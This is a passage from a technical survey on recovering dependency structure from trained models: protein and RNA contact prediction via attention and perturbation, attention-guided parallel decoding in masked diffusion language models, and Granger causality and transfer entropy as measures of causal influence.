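4. Centre the table, reduce each pair of positions to one number with the Frobenius norm, make the result symmetric and apply the APC.

If the model were a Potts model, the change in step 2 would be Wᵢⱼ(a,b) − Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ,b). The second term is the same for every a, so centring removes it and leaves the couplings. Unlike the MI procedure described earlier, this method keeps the rest of the protein visible and gives every substitution equal weight, however improbable.

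On 1,431 proteins, the Jacobian of ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b, had an average precision of 80% for the top L/2 long-range pairs, without using any structure labels. A linear model fitted to alignments reached 67%, and a contact predictor trained on known structures reached 87%. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* replicated the Jacobian result on a sample of 50 of these proteins.

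Substituting letters worked better than making very small changes to the input. Gradient attribution measures sensitivity to such small changes, so it can miss a dependence that appears only when one letter replaces another.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how ESM-2 predicts which positions touch. They hid a whole protein except for two short segments known to interact, then gradually revealed the letters around them. In one protein, the model predicted no contact between the segments with 13 letters revealed on each side, and the complete contact with 14. Revealing nearby letters was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. They conclude that ESM-2 recognises pairs of sequence motifs and looks up stored statistics about how they interact. A link recovered from the model may thus reflect what usually happens in related proteins. When they tested protein variants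 with a large piece missing, structure predictors still gave the remaining part its usual shape, even where that shape was physically improbable.

### Attention against perturbation in newer tests

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same models. A model may have seen its test proteins or their close relatives during training, so the main test used 29 proteins that were released later and had no close matches in a large sequence database. The table shows the results for ESM-2 with 650 million parameters.

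| Method | Uses labelled contacts? | Precision of top L/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | no | 16.3% |
| Average of heads in the last 30% of layers | no | 30.3% |
| Categorical Jacobian | no | 36.9% |
| Best single head | yes | 39.6% |
| Regression on all heads | yes | 45.7% |
| Average of the ten best heads | yes | 45.9% |

The ten best heads clearly beat the Jacobian, and they need only one forward pass per protein, while the Jacobian needs about 19 for every position. Ten labelled proteins were enough to choose them. Combining the heads with the Jacobian didn't improve the results further, so there was no sign that the Jacobian contained contact information the selected heads lacked.

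But only the attention method used labels in this comparison. Without them, attention did worse than the Jacobian, even with the helpful assumption that contact heads are in the late layers. Some attention heads do contain the contacts, but finding those heads requires outside information about which links are real. Once the right heads were known, a simple average of them did as well as the regression.

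The selected heads also led by 5.9 to 9.4 points in three other models. In ESM Cambrian, a newer model from 2024, the lead was 6.3 to 7.8 points, though its training data may have included some of the test proteins. Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower on the 29 new proteins than on an older benchmark. Some of this drop is probably because the new proteins are harder, but earlier results may also have overstated how well the methods work on unfamiliar proteins.

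Neither method worked well on two ProGen2 models, which read proteins from left to right. In the larger one, the best head reached 19.3% on the older benchmark, compared with 67.8% for ESM-2. A causal mask might make contact heads less useful, but Thorstenson doesn't claim that the mask is the cause, because both models belong to the same family and differ from ESM-2 in other ways.

### Renaming the amino acids

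A language model may find the same contacts as a Potts model but compute them differently. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by consistently swapping the names of the amino acids, for example writing every A as K. Renaming doesn't change MI, and a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment gives the same contacts.

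Over nine proteins, only 1.5% of ESM-2's top contact predictions survived a random renaming of all 20 amino-acid letters. When Batra and Keluskar exchanged letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, 65.5% survived. This exchange changes only 15 of the 20 letters, so they also ran a control on one protein, cytochrome c. Exchanges within groups changed 76 of its 104 positions and preserved 69.9% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved 1.3%. In another protein, however, exchanges within groups preserved only 7.1%.

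Unsurprisingly, a model trained on ordinary proteins fails on renamed ones. ESM-2 reads one sequence at a time, so it has no alignment from which to work out the new code. Its failure is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that it looks up statistics learned in training, much as the transformer in Feder and Urbanke's relabelling test kept using an old code. The result for MSA Transformer is more informative, because that model reads a whole alignment and could in principle compute the dependencies afresh, yet it preserved only 14.7% of its contacts. Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contacts alone do not show that a model infers them from how columns vary together.

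### Pairings in RNA

RNA also folds, but it has only four letters. Its main contacts are base pairs, usually A with U and G with C. A mutation on one side of a pair often needs a matching mutation on the other to preserve the pairing. Since cells copy RNA from DNA, models trained on genomes can learn these dependencies too.

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, measure them with a method similar to the categorical Jacobian. They replace the letter at position i with each of the three alternatives and record the largest change in the odds of any letter k at position j:

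$$e_{ij}=\max_{v\ne x_i,\;k}\left|\log_2\frac{\text{odds}(X_j=k\mid X_i=v,\text{rest})}{\text{odds}(X_j=k\mid X_i=x_i,\text{rest})}\right|$$

If a substitution raises the probability of a letter from 10% to 90%, the letter's odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which gives a score of 6.3. The table of these scores is a nucleotide dependency map. Because each score is a maximum, one rare substitution can make it high, whereas MI would give that substitution little weight.

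The maps recovered almost all the base pairs of 172 yeast transfer RNAs, small molecules used in making proteins, with very few errors. Substitution worked better than gradients or masking the letter at i. With RiNALMo, a model trained on RNA, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.9 for most RNA families, meaning that a true pair outscored a randomly chosen false one more than 90% of the time. But false pairs are so numerous that many can still score highly.

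Programs designed to predict base pairs still did so better than the maps. The maps were better at detecting unusual contacts in the three-dimensional fold, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.64 for a version of RiNALMo trained on known base pairs. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also used the maps to find four previously unreported structures in *E. coli*. Chemical experiments and alignments supported these findings.

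A strong dependency in DNA or RNA is not always a contact. Base-paired stems appear in the maps as diagonal stripes, because the letters on one side pair with those on the other in reverse order. Repeated sequences produce stripes in the opposite direction, and sites where proteins bind to DNA appear as solid blocks. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports similar links among binding sites and splice sites in a newer model. Some patterns come from the model's design, such as the false blocks along the diagonal in maps from one family of models, which predicts six letters at a time.

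The best way to perturb a model may also differ between proteins and RNA. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* finds that the categorical Jacobian is noisy on RNA models and proposes a perturbation method that gives a clearer signal. It also warns that memorisation affects common tests of RNA structure prediction.

Training data made an even larger difference in the comparison by Tomaz da Silva and colleagues. Models trained only on human genomes did not meaningfully learn the structure of human transfer RNAs, whatever their size or design, while models trained on many species learned at least part of it, even with no human DNA in their training data. This is probably because these molecules hardly vary between people. If the letters at two positions never change, their MI is zero, however important their contact is, so finding which letters change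 together requires sequences from other species.

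## Can attention show a diffusion language model which words to fill in together?

Masked diffusion language models can fill in several hidden words in one pass, which is faster than writing one word at a time, but words chosen separately may not fit together. A decoder, the procedure that decides which positions to fill at each step, therefore needs an estimate of which hidden words depend on each other. Several recent decoders get this estimate from attention weights, which the model has already computed. The weights contain some of this information but rank the dependencies in a given text only roughly. One decoder that appeared to benefit from attention was mostly filling in words from left to right.

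### The joint dependence error

*DAPD* uses the prompt "The capital of [M] is [M]", where each [M] is a hidden word, to illustrate the problem. Suppose that France with Paris and England with London are equally likely. The model, predicting each word separately, correctly gives 50/50 odds for the country and 50/50 for the city. But if the decoder draws the two words independently, half of the results are wrong, such as "The capital of France is London". Filling in the country first would avoid this, but the model would have to run again to predict the city.

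*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) splits the error from filling a set S of positions together into two parts. Let q be the true distribution given the visible text, and p the model's predictions:

$$D\Big(q(x_S)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in S}p(x_i)\Big)=\sum_{i\in S}D\big(q(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i)\big)+D\Big(q(x_S)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i\in S}q(x_i)\Big)$$

This follows from multiplying and dividing by the product of the q(xᵢ) inside the logarithm. The first part, the model error, shrinks as the predictions improve, but the second, the joint dependence error, remains even if every prediction is perfect. In the example, each correct pair has a probability of 0.5, but a decoder that draws the words independently gives it only 0.25, so the error is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit.

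For two positions, the joint dependence error is their mutual information given the visible text. For larger sets, looking only at pairs can underestimate the error. For example, if two hidden bits are independent coin flips and a third is their exclusive-or, filling in all three together has an error of 1 bit, although no pair shares any information.

The separate predictions can't determine this error, because two unrelated coin flips would also give two 50/50 predictions. They do limit it. The joint dependence error equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, and the joint entropy is at least as large as the largest separate one. So

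$$\text{joint dependence error}\le\sum_{i\in S}H(X_i)-\max_{i\in S}H(X_i).$$

*Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* proposes the EB-Sampler, a decoder that adds positions to the set as long as this bound stays below a chosen limit.

The bound is quite informative. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, estimated the joint dependence of blocks of four adjacent positions in four versions of LLaDA and Dream, two open diffusion models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. They revealed each block in 64 random orders and added up the remaining entropies. In three of the four versions, the dependence was typically about half the bound, and the best prediction from the separate distributions was off by about one bit. A decoder that uses attention has to improve on this baseline, which doesn't need attention.

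Their work also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. LLaDA's output at a position predicts the token there, while Dream's predicts the token one position later. When Asadov and colleagues deliberately read Dream's output at the wrong position, the median dependence in one setting was below −4 bits, which is impossible. In Dream, the row of last-layer attention that feeds a prediction is also one position before the predicted token.

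### DAPD's graph of masked positions

*DAPD* turns attention into a graph and fills positions that have no link between them. Each step works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads in the last 30% of layers, then average the two directions for each pair of masked positions.
2. Link every pair whose score is above a threshold.
3. Sort the positions by the sum of their scores times the model's confidence, which is the probability of its most likely token.
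4. Go down the list and select each position that has no link to one already selected.
5. Fill all the selected positions.

The sorting favours positions with many strong links. Filling them early removes many links at once, which should allow larger sets later. Once more than half the text is finished, the method also uses a confidence threshold of 0.9.

The synthetic test of this graph used sequences of nine tokens. The first five, X₁ to X₅, were drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2, and the other four were sums of neighbouring pairs modulo 3. Y₁, for example, was the remainder after dividing X₁ + X₂ by 3. Each sum and its two inputs form a triangle in the true Markov random field. Attention from the last two of eight layers gave an AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.73 for the first layer alone.

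Nearness can't explain this result, because eight of the twelve true links join positions four or five places apart. But unlike real sentences, all the training sequences had the same graph, so the model could store it in its weights, as in the task that Nichani and colleagues studied. A high AUC also doesn't provide a threshold, and the paper acknowledges that choosing one is difficult.

On real tasks, the method's main benefit is speed. When *DAPD* put five unrelated trivia questions in one prompt, LLaDA answered 52.1% correctly in 66 steps using the method, compared with 52.6% in 256 steps when it filled one position at a time. Fast-dLLM, which fills every position above a confidence threshold, needed 124 steps to match DAPD's accuracy. Unrelated questions are the ideal case for parallel filling. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where each line builds on the last, DAPD took fewer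 steps than Fast-dLLM (49 compared with 73) but was less accurate (71.7% compared with 76.8%).

### Does low attention mean independence?

Inferring conditional independence from low attention ignores the indirect influence that one position can have on another through other positions and layers. The inference also concerns the prediction for one position when all the other words are known, but the decoder reads the attention weights while many of those words are still masked. The argument therefore works only if a low weight stays low after the decoder has filled them in.

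*Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026) gives this some support. In Dream's last layer, each token attended to largely the same tokens throughout generation of an answer. But a few tokens in the same attention maps received attention from many other positions. If such a token is still masked, the graph will link it to almost every other position, whether or not its value affects theirs.

Even a perfect graph would not make the selection safe. A missing link between two positions only guarantees that they are independent given all other positions, including those still masked. For them to be independent given only the visible text, that text must block every path between them.

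The synthetic data from *DAPD* contain an example of this failure. Suppose the decoder has filled in all four sums. Each X now determines the next, so the five X positions form a chain. X₂ and X₄ have no direct link, so the decoder can fill them together under the rule, even though X₂ determines X₄ through X₃. If the decoder draws them independently, they will be consistent only a third of the time. The synthetic experiment couldn't detect this problem because it filled one position at a time and checked only the graph.

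The paper states that unlinked positions may still be dependent. It makes two arguments for not requiring full separation: this would leave very few positions to fill together, and dependence through indirect paths alone is negligible in natural language. The first argument is reasonable, but the second needs evidence. In a calculation, for instance, a wrong intermediate result can change the final answer through several steps.

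### Attention as a discount

Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid a strict division into linked and unlinked pairs. Their method, ADAS, builds the set one position at a time and scores each candidate i by

$$c_i-40\sum_{s\in S}\alpha_{is}(1-c_s),$$

where c is confidence, S is the set selected so far, and α is the last layer's attention averaged over heads. Suppose a candidate has a confidence of 0.9 and gives a weight of 0.01 to a selected position with a confidence of 0.6. Its score falls by 40 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.16, to 0.74. If the selected position had a confidence of 0.99, the score would fall by only 0.004. This makes sense because an almost certain token has little entropy, so it can't share much information with any other.

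To test whether attention predicts influence, they stopped LLaDA and Dream partway through answers to maths and programming problems. At each stop, they filled in the model's most confident prediction for a masked position, then measured how much its predictions changed at the seven other positions that a simple decoder would have filled in the same step. This gave 500 stops and 3,500 pairs of positions for each model on each of four benchmarks.

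| Score compared with the KL change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention, among the seven positions at one stop | 0.204–0.436 |
| Attention, across all 3,500 pairs | 0.284–0.545 |
| Attention × uncertainty of the revealed token, across all pairs | 0.782–0.841 |

Much of the strong result in the last row may have little to do with attention. If the model is already sure of a token, revealing it changes nothing, however much attention it receives. Sahin and colleagues don't report the correlation for uncertainty alone, so we can't tell how much attention adds. The first row isolates attention better, because all seven positions at a stop share the same revealed token and the same uncertainty. It shows a real but modest relationship in all eight settings.

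A modest signal can be useful when the alternative is to ignore dependence. In the 1,098 states where ADAS and plain confidence disagreed about the second position to fill, the position ADAS postponed had an average KL change of 0.793, compared with 0.230 for the one it chose instead. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filling eight positions per step lowered LLaDA's score from 35.4% to 5.5%, and the discount raised it to 20.1%. The benefit was less reliable with fewer positions per step. With two per step on GSM8K, the discount lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 59.7%.

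The discount also helped the EB-Sampler. In settings where the original decoder filled at least four positions per step on average, the gain at equal numbers of passes was 9.1 points for LLaDA and 12.5 for Dream. Attention thus seems to provide useful information beyond the entropies. Some of the benefit may come from position, because attention tends to favour nearby tokens, so a discount based on it spreads the chosen positions apart. But first-layer attention helped less than last-layer attention (9.8% against 20.1% in the HumanEval test), which suggests that distance doesn't explain all of the benefit. A discount based only on distance would be a useful control.

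Other decoders use the same weights differently. *Cluster-Level Attention-Guided Parallel Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) clusters neighbouring tokens that the model predicts confidently, then uses attention to avoid filling conflicting clusters together. *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fills positions from highest to lowest total attention.

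### DOS and left-to-right writing

Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), in *DOS*, select positions by how ready they are to fill, rather than by which ones conflict. Their decoder scores each masked position by its total attention to text that is already visible, and fills the highest-scoring positions first. Because each position's attention weights sum to 1, these are also the positions with the least attention to masked ones.

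LLaDA's reported score on GSM8K was 84.3% with DOS and at most 33.8% with rules based on confidence, entropy or margin (the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens). But the confidence rules had a problem unrelated to dependencies between words. The model fills a fixed number of positions and pads short answers with end-of-text tokens. These are easy to predict near the end of the window, so a confidence rule may fill them in first and leave too little room for the answer.

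*Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a fix from LLaDA's developers that postpones any position where end-of-text is the top prediction, unless end-of-text is the top prediction at every position. The paper also added a baseline that writes from left to right. All methods filled one position per step. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Sudoku scored by cell.

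| Method | LLaDA: GSM8K | LLaDA: code (MBPP) | LLaDA: Sudoku | Dream: GSM8K | Dream: code (MBPP) | Dream: Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin, no fix | 50.3 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.7 | 47.4 | 72.2 |
| Largest margin, with fix | 64.4 | 42.8 | 39.3 | 81.1 | 55.8 | 70.3 |
| DOS, first layer, no fix | 77.0 | 37.8 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 49.4 |
| Left to right | 77.0 | 37.8 | 21.7 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 49.4 |

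The fix removed DOS's lead on GSM8K with Dream and on code with LLaDA. With first-layer attention, DOS had the same scores as left-to-right writing on all seven tasks. The share of position pairs it filled in a different order from left-to-right writing rounded to zero on every task.

The likely cause is positional decay, meaning that first-layer attention tends to weaken with distance. At the start, the only visible text is the prompt, which is to the left of the answer, so the masked position next to the prompt gets the highest score. After the decoder fills that position, the next one gets the highest score. With attention from late layers, LLaDA still wrote nearly from left to right. Dream departed further from that order, but its accuracy did not clearly improve on any task.

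Left-to-right order suits a maths problem, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but not Sudoku, where a cell depends on its row, column and box. DOS did much worse on Sudoku than the confidence rules. The original paper's results also suggest that left-to-right order helps with maths. When Zhou and colleagues made the other methods complete one block of 32 positions before starting the next, those methods scored 82.6–83.4% on GSM8K, close to DOS's 84.3%.

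This critique is compatible with the result of ADAS's intervention test, because the critique concerns attention to visible text and the test concerned attention between masked positions. Also, the conflicts that DAPD and ADAS are meant to avoid don't arise when a model fills only one position per step.

### When could another token overturn a prediction?

Berrayana and colleagues still think that a decoder should wait for relevant information. In 4×4 Sudoku, LLaDA got a cell wrong 1.0% of the time after they revealed seven cells from its row, column and box, but 60.2% of the time after they revealed seven other cells. To measure readiness without attention, they define the Pre-Commit score of a masked position v:

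$$\mu(v)=\max_{u}\,D\big(p(X_v\mid X_u=x_u^*,\,C)\,\big\|\,p(X_v\mid C)\big)$$

C is the visible text, u is any other masked position, and xᵤ* is the correct token there. The score is the largest change in the prediction for v from revealing any one correct token.

A position with a large enough margin is safe from any such change. Pinsker's inequality says that if two distributions have a KL divergence of D nats, no probability differs between them by more than √(D/2). Revealing one token can therefore lower the probability of the top candidate by at most √(μ/2) and raise that of a rival by at most the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by at most

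$$2\sqrt{\mu/2}=\sqrt{2\mu}.$$

If the margin m is greater than √(2μ), the top candidate stays on top. For example, if the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the margin is 0.5, and no single token can change the choice when μ is below 0.125 nats. Since the margin can't exceed 1, the guarantee never applies when μ is 0.5 nats or more. The same proof covers revealing several tokens at once if μ is defined as the largest change that any set of that size can cause.

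In Sudoku tests with LLaDA, the condition held for 3,777 reveals on 4×4 boards and 467 on 9×9 boards, and the top prediction never changed in any of them. The theorem guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the calculations were correct. How often the condition holds is more informative. In 100 larger puzzles with Dream, it held for 62.9% of the cells filled by the margin rule and 47.4% of those filled by DOS. A single correct token would have changed 23.9% of the margin rule's choices and 40.5% of DOS's.

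Of the choices that one token could overturn, only 7.5% were correct under the margin rule and 20.7% under DOS, compared with 77% and 73% of the guaranteed choices. So in most cases the margin rule already delays a choice until relevant information is available, without measuring dependence. But about a quarter of the guaranteed choices were wrong, because a prediction can be stable but mistaken, or correcting it may take several more tokens. A decoder also can't compute the Pre-Commit score, which requires the correct answers.

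### Two different KL tests

ADAS and the Pre-Commit score both measure how much a prediction changes when one token is revealed. Their numbers aren't comparable because ADAS reveals the model's own most likely token, which is what a decoder would write, while the Pre-Commit score reveals the correct one. The Pre-Commit score therefore measures the effect of information the model lacks, but Berrayana and colleagues point out that revealing a confident but wrong prediction instead could reinforce the error and hide a real dependency.

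A model's top prediction also usually causes a smaller change than a surprising token would. Mutual information averages over both kinds of token, while each of these tests uses only one term of that average for each pair.

The tests also use opposite directions of KL divergence. The Pre-Commit score puts the new prediction first, as mutual information does, while ADAS puts the old one first. Suppose a Sudoku cell is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and a newly revealed 3 in the same row lowers the probability of 3 to 0.001. The divergence is 0.69 nats with the new prediction first and 2.76 nats with the old one first. Pinsker's inequality holds in both directions, but the guarantee would need the score to use the same direction as the inequality. ADAS's correlations use only ranks, so a few huge values can't dominate them, but the choice of direction can change which of two positions ranks higher.

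### Testing dependence without attention

A decoder can also run such a test while it writes. PUNT, the method in *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing*, tests whole groups of positions:

1. Draw a candidate token for every masked position, and sort the positions by confidence.
2. Split them into two halves, temporarily fill one half with its candidates, and run the model again.
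3. Drop any position in the other half whose prediction changed by more than a set KL divergence.
4. Repeat with new splits until every pair has been on opposite sides at least once.

For four positions, the first split reveals 1 and 2 to test 3 and 4, and the second reveals 1 and 3 to test 2 and 4. Testing m positions takes about log₂ m extra passes, so 64 positions need six. PUNT checks only the tokens it is about to write, which takes much less computation than averaging over all possible tokens. It assumes that if revealing a group doesn't change a prediction, revealing part of the group wouldn't either. The assumption fails when two tokens in the group have opposite effects that cancel.

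Group tests can detect some exclusive-or patterns that pairwise scores miss. If position 3 is the exclusive-or of positions 1 and 2, the first split reveals both inputs, which makes the prediction for 3 certain. But if position 4 is the exclusive-or of 2 and 3, neither split reveals both inputs when PUNT tests 4, so it would keep positions 2, 3 and 4. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, PUNT's accuracy was up to 16% higher than other methods', including filling one position at a time.

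*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Ringel, Ali and Romano, 2026) moves the extra passes to training. Like the network that Wang and colleagues trained to predict mutual information, its network predicts a table of pairwise dependence from the large model's hidden states. The entry Dᵢⱼ is the average change in the prediction for i when j is revealed, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the capital example, revealing the country changes the prediction for the city from 50/50 to certain, so the entry is 0.5.

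The network has the same query and key structure as an attention head, but it learns from measured changes in predictions and replaces the softmax with a function that maps each entry separately to a value between 0 and 1. A row of the table therefore doesn't have to sum to 1. A position that depends on no others can have a row near zero, and one that depends on two others can have two large entries.

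To choose a set, the decoder starts with the leftmost masked position. It then repeatedly adds the confidently predicted position that depends least on those already chosen, until the total dependence would exceed a limit τ. Ringel and colleagues prove that the joint distribution and the product of separate predictions differ by at most τ in total variation. The proof replaces independent draws with dependent ones, one position at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution by at most the influence of the earlier positions on the new one, and by the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of these influences.

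The proof assumes that the values of Dᵢⱼ are exact and that the joint influence of several tokens is no greater than the sum of their separate influences. Exclusive-or violates the second assumption, because each input has no influence alone but the two together have an influence of 0.5. In a test on 5,000 responses, fewer than 6% of cases violated this assumption. However, the test used random sets of positions, while the decoder looks for sets with low pairwise dependence, where a hidden joint dependence would do the most harm.

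With τ = 0.04, Dream averaged 53.3% on three benchmarks using the method, compared with 51.8% when it filled the most certain position one at a time and 53.0% when it wrote one word at a time from left to right. The method ran 1.9 times as fast as filling the most certain position one at a time, so the clear gain is in speed. Ringel and colleagues compared their method with rules based on confidence, entropy and order but not with DAPD or ADAS, so it is unclear how much better a trained predictor is than the attention weights the model already provides.

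## When does a dependency graph support a causal claim?

A decoder that fills in several words at once can use a graph of which words depend on each other, whatever the reason for the dependence. A causal claim also requires that changing one thing would change another. We can intervene in the process that produced the data and see what else in the world changes, or we can intervene in the trained model and see how its predictions change.

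An input can affect a model's forecast without affecting the thing being forecast. Suppose clouds always drift from west to east, so a light sensor in the east repeats the readings of one in the west an hour later. A good forecasting model for the eastern sensor will use the western readings, and editing those readings in its input will change its forecast. But covering the western sensor with a cloth wouldn't change the eastern sensor's readings.

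### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Causes come before their effects, so data recorded over time contain some information about direction. Granger causality, which comes from econometrics, uses this. A series Y Granger-causes a series X if the past of Y improves predictions of X beyond what X's own past allows. The usual test fits two linear regressions, one that predicts X from its own past and one that also uses the past of Y, and compares the variances of their errors:

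$$F_{Y\to X}=\ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{error without }Y)}{\operatorname{var}(\text{error with }Y)}$$

Transfer entropy applies the same idea to whole distributions. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined it in 2000 as the average KL divergence between the prediction for X from both pasts and the prediction from X's past alone. This is a conditional mutual information:

$$T_{Y\to X}=I(X_t;\,Y_{\text{past}}\mid X_{\text{past}})$$

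Conditioning on X's past matters because two series can have mutual information even when no information passes between them. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighbouring sites settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Their mutual information was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero because each site's own past already determined its next value.

For Gaussian data, the two measures are the same apart from a factor of two, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved. The entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ ln(2πe v) nats. Transfer entropy is the entropy of X given its own past, minus its entropy given both pasts. The constants cancel, which leaves

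$$T_{Y\to X}=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{error without }Y)}{\operatorname{var}(\text{error with }Y)}=\tfrac12F_{Y\to X}.$$

Linear regression therefore captures every dependency in Gaussian data. In other data, transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear effects, but it is harder to estimate and to test for significance.

### Hidden causes and effects within one time step

Neither measure can distinguish the dependence between the light sensors from a causal link. If each hour is cloudy or clear with equal probability, independently of the others, the transfer entropy from west to east is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if a cable copied the western reading to the eastern sensor. Only recording the clouds and conditioning on them would lower the transfer entropy to zero.

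Schreiber measured transfer entropy between the heart and breathing rates of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. It was larger from heart to breath than the other way, which fitted the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed a threshold. But he noted that both rates could be responding to a common external trigger.

Even when we have recorded every series, testing them two at a time can produce false links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that in networks shaped like directed trees, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many links that don't exist. The paper proposes causation entropy, which also conditions on other series.

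Effects that happen faster than the sampling rate cause a different problem. Suppose we record a lamp's state and the brightness of the room once an hour, although the lamp brightens the room at once. If someone switches the lamp on or off at random each hour, its past gives no information about the current brightness, so the transfer entropy from lamp to brightness is zero. If the lamp usually stays as it was and the brightness readings are noisy, the lamp's last state helps predict the brightness. We would then find a link with a delay of an hour, although the real effect has no delay.

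Treating transfer entropy as an amount that flows from one series to another can also be misleading. *Information Flows?* (2015) objects that transfer entropy attributes joint influences to a single source. For example, let each new value of X be the exclusive-or of the last values of X and Y, where Y is a series of independent fair coin flips. The transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, although the last values of X and Y give information about the new value only when taken together.

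Barnett and colleagues accept that Granger causality isn't the same as physical causation, which we can identify unambiguously only by perturbing a system and observing the result.

### Measuring an arrow by cutting it

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) shows that mutual information and transfer entropy can both mismeasure the strength of an arrow, even when the causal graph is already known. Mutual information can be positive between two effects of a common cause when no arrow joins them. Transfer entropy can be close to zero when the influence is nearly as strong as possible.

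Their example of the second failure uses two binary series, X and Y. Each value of Y copies the previous value of X, and each value of X copies the previous value of Y, with occasional errors. The value of Y two steps ago therefore affects its present value through X. As the errors become rarer, Y's own past predicts Y almost as well as X does, so X appears to add nothing. Their formulas give the following values.

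| Copying errors | Transfer entropy, X to Y | Causal strength, X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.211 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 1% | 0.060 bits | 0.919 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.009 bits | 0.989 bits |

The last column is Janzing and colleagues' own measure. To find the strength of the arrow from X to Y, they cut it and feed Y a random value of X, drawn from X's overall distribution independently of everything else. All other mechanisms stay the same. The strength is the KL divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If Z stands for Y's other parents,

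$$C_{X\to Y}=D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}),\qquad P_{\text{cut}}(y\mid x,z)=\sum_{x'}P(x')\,P(y\mid x',z).$$

They illustrate the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to request it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or whether they requested one.

If we multiply and divide by P(y | z) inside the logarithm, the strength splits into two parts:

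$$C_{X\to Y}=I(X;Y\mid Z)+\mathbb E_z\big[D\big(P(Y\mid z)\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}(Y\mid z)\big)\big]$$

The first part, conditional MI, is the loss from ignoring the arrow when we can still guess X from Z. If X is almost a copy of Z, the guess is nearly perfect and the loss is small. Cutting the arrow makes the guess useless, and the second part accounts for this. The second part is zero when X and Z are independent, so conditional MI is then the right measure.

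The same thing happens with continuous data. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives a correlation penalty that applies to both measures in its title. Suppose the next value of X is a multiple of its current value, plus the current value of Y, plus noise, where Y and the noise both have variance 1. If X and Y are currently uncorrelated, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.5 bits. If their correlation is 0.99, it falls to 0.014 bits, although the effect of Y on X hasn't changed. The causal strength measured by cutting the arrow from Y to X is 0.5 bits in both cases.

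Cutting one arrow at a time can still miss an influence. Janzing and colleagues consider a sender that transmits a bit over several channels to a receiver, which takes a majority vote. With three perfect channels, cutting any one arrow into the receiver changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of zero. Cutting two together gives a strength of 0.415 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit.

The strengths of individual arrows can also add up to more than their combined strength. If a variable is the exclusive-or of two identical fair bits, each arrow has a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues didn't intend their measure to quantify each cause's contribution to an effect.

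To compute this measure, we need the correct graph, no hidden common causes, and knowledge of how Y responds to combinations of its parents' values that may never occur in the data. We can use it to measure the strength of the arrows in a causal graph, but not to check whether those arrows are correct.

### A theorem about forecasters

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* gives conditions under which a forecaster does reveal the right arrows. It considers several series in which each value depends on some earlier values, its parents, and makes four assumptions:

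- Once we know a variable's parents, any hidden influence on it is independent of the other past values.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The forecaster's window is long enough to include all the parents.
- The data are faithful to the graph.

To test for a link from series j to series i with a delay of ℓ steps, we measure how sensitive the predicted distribution of i is to that past value of j:

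$$H=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\log p(X_{i,t}\mid\text{past})\right)^2\right]$$

The theorem states that H is positive if there is a link and zero if there isn't. The proof has three steps:

1. H is zero only if the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The predicted distribution then doesn't depend on that past value, so the target is independent of it given all the other past values.
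2. If the past value isn't a parent, the first assumption implies this independence, so H is zero.
3. If it is a parent, faithfulness rules the independence out, so H is positive.

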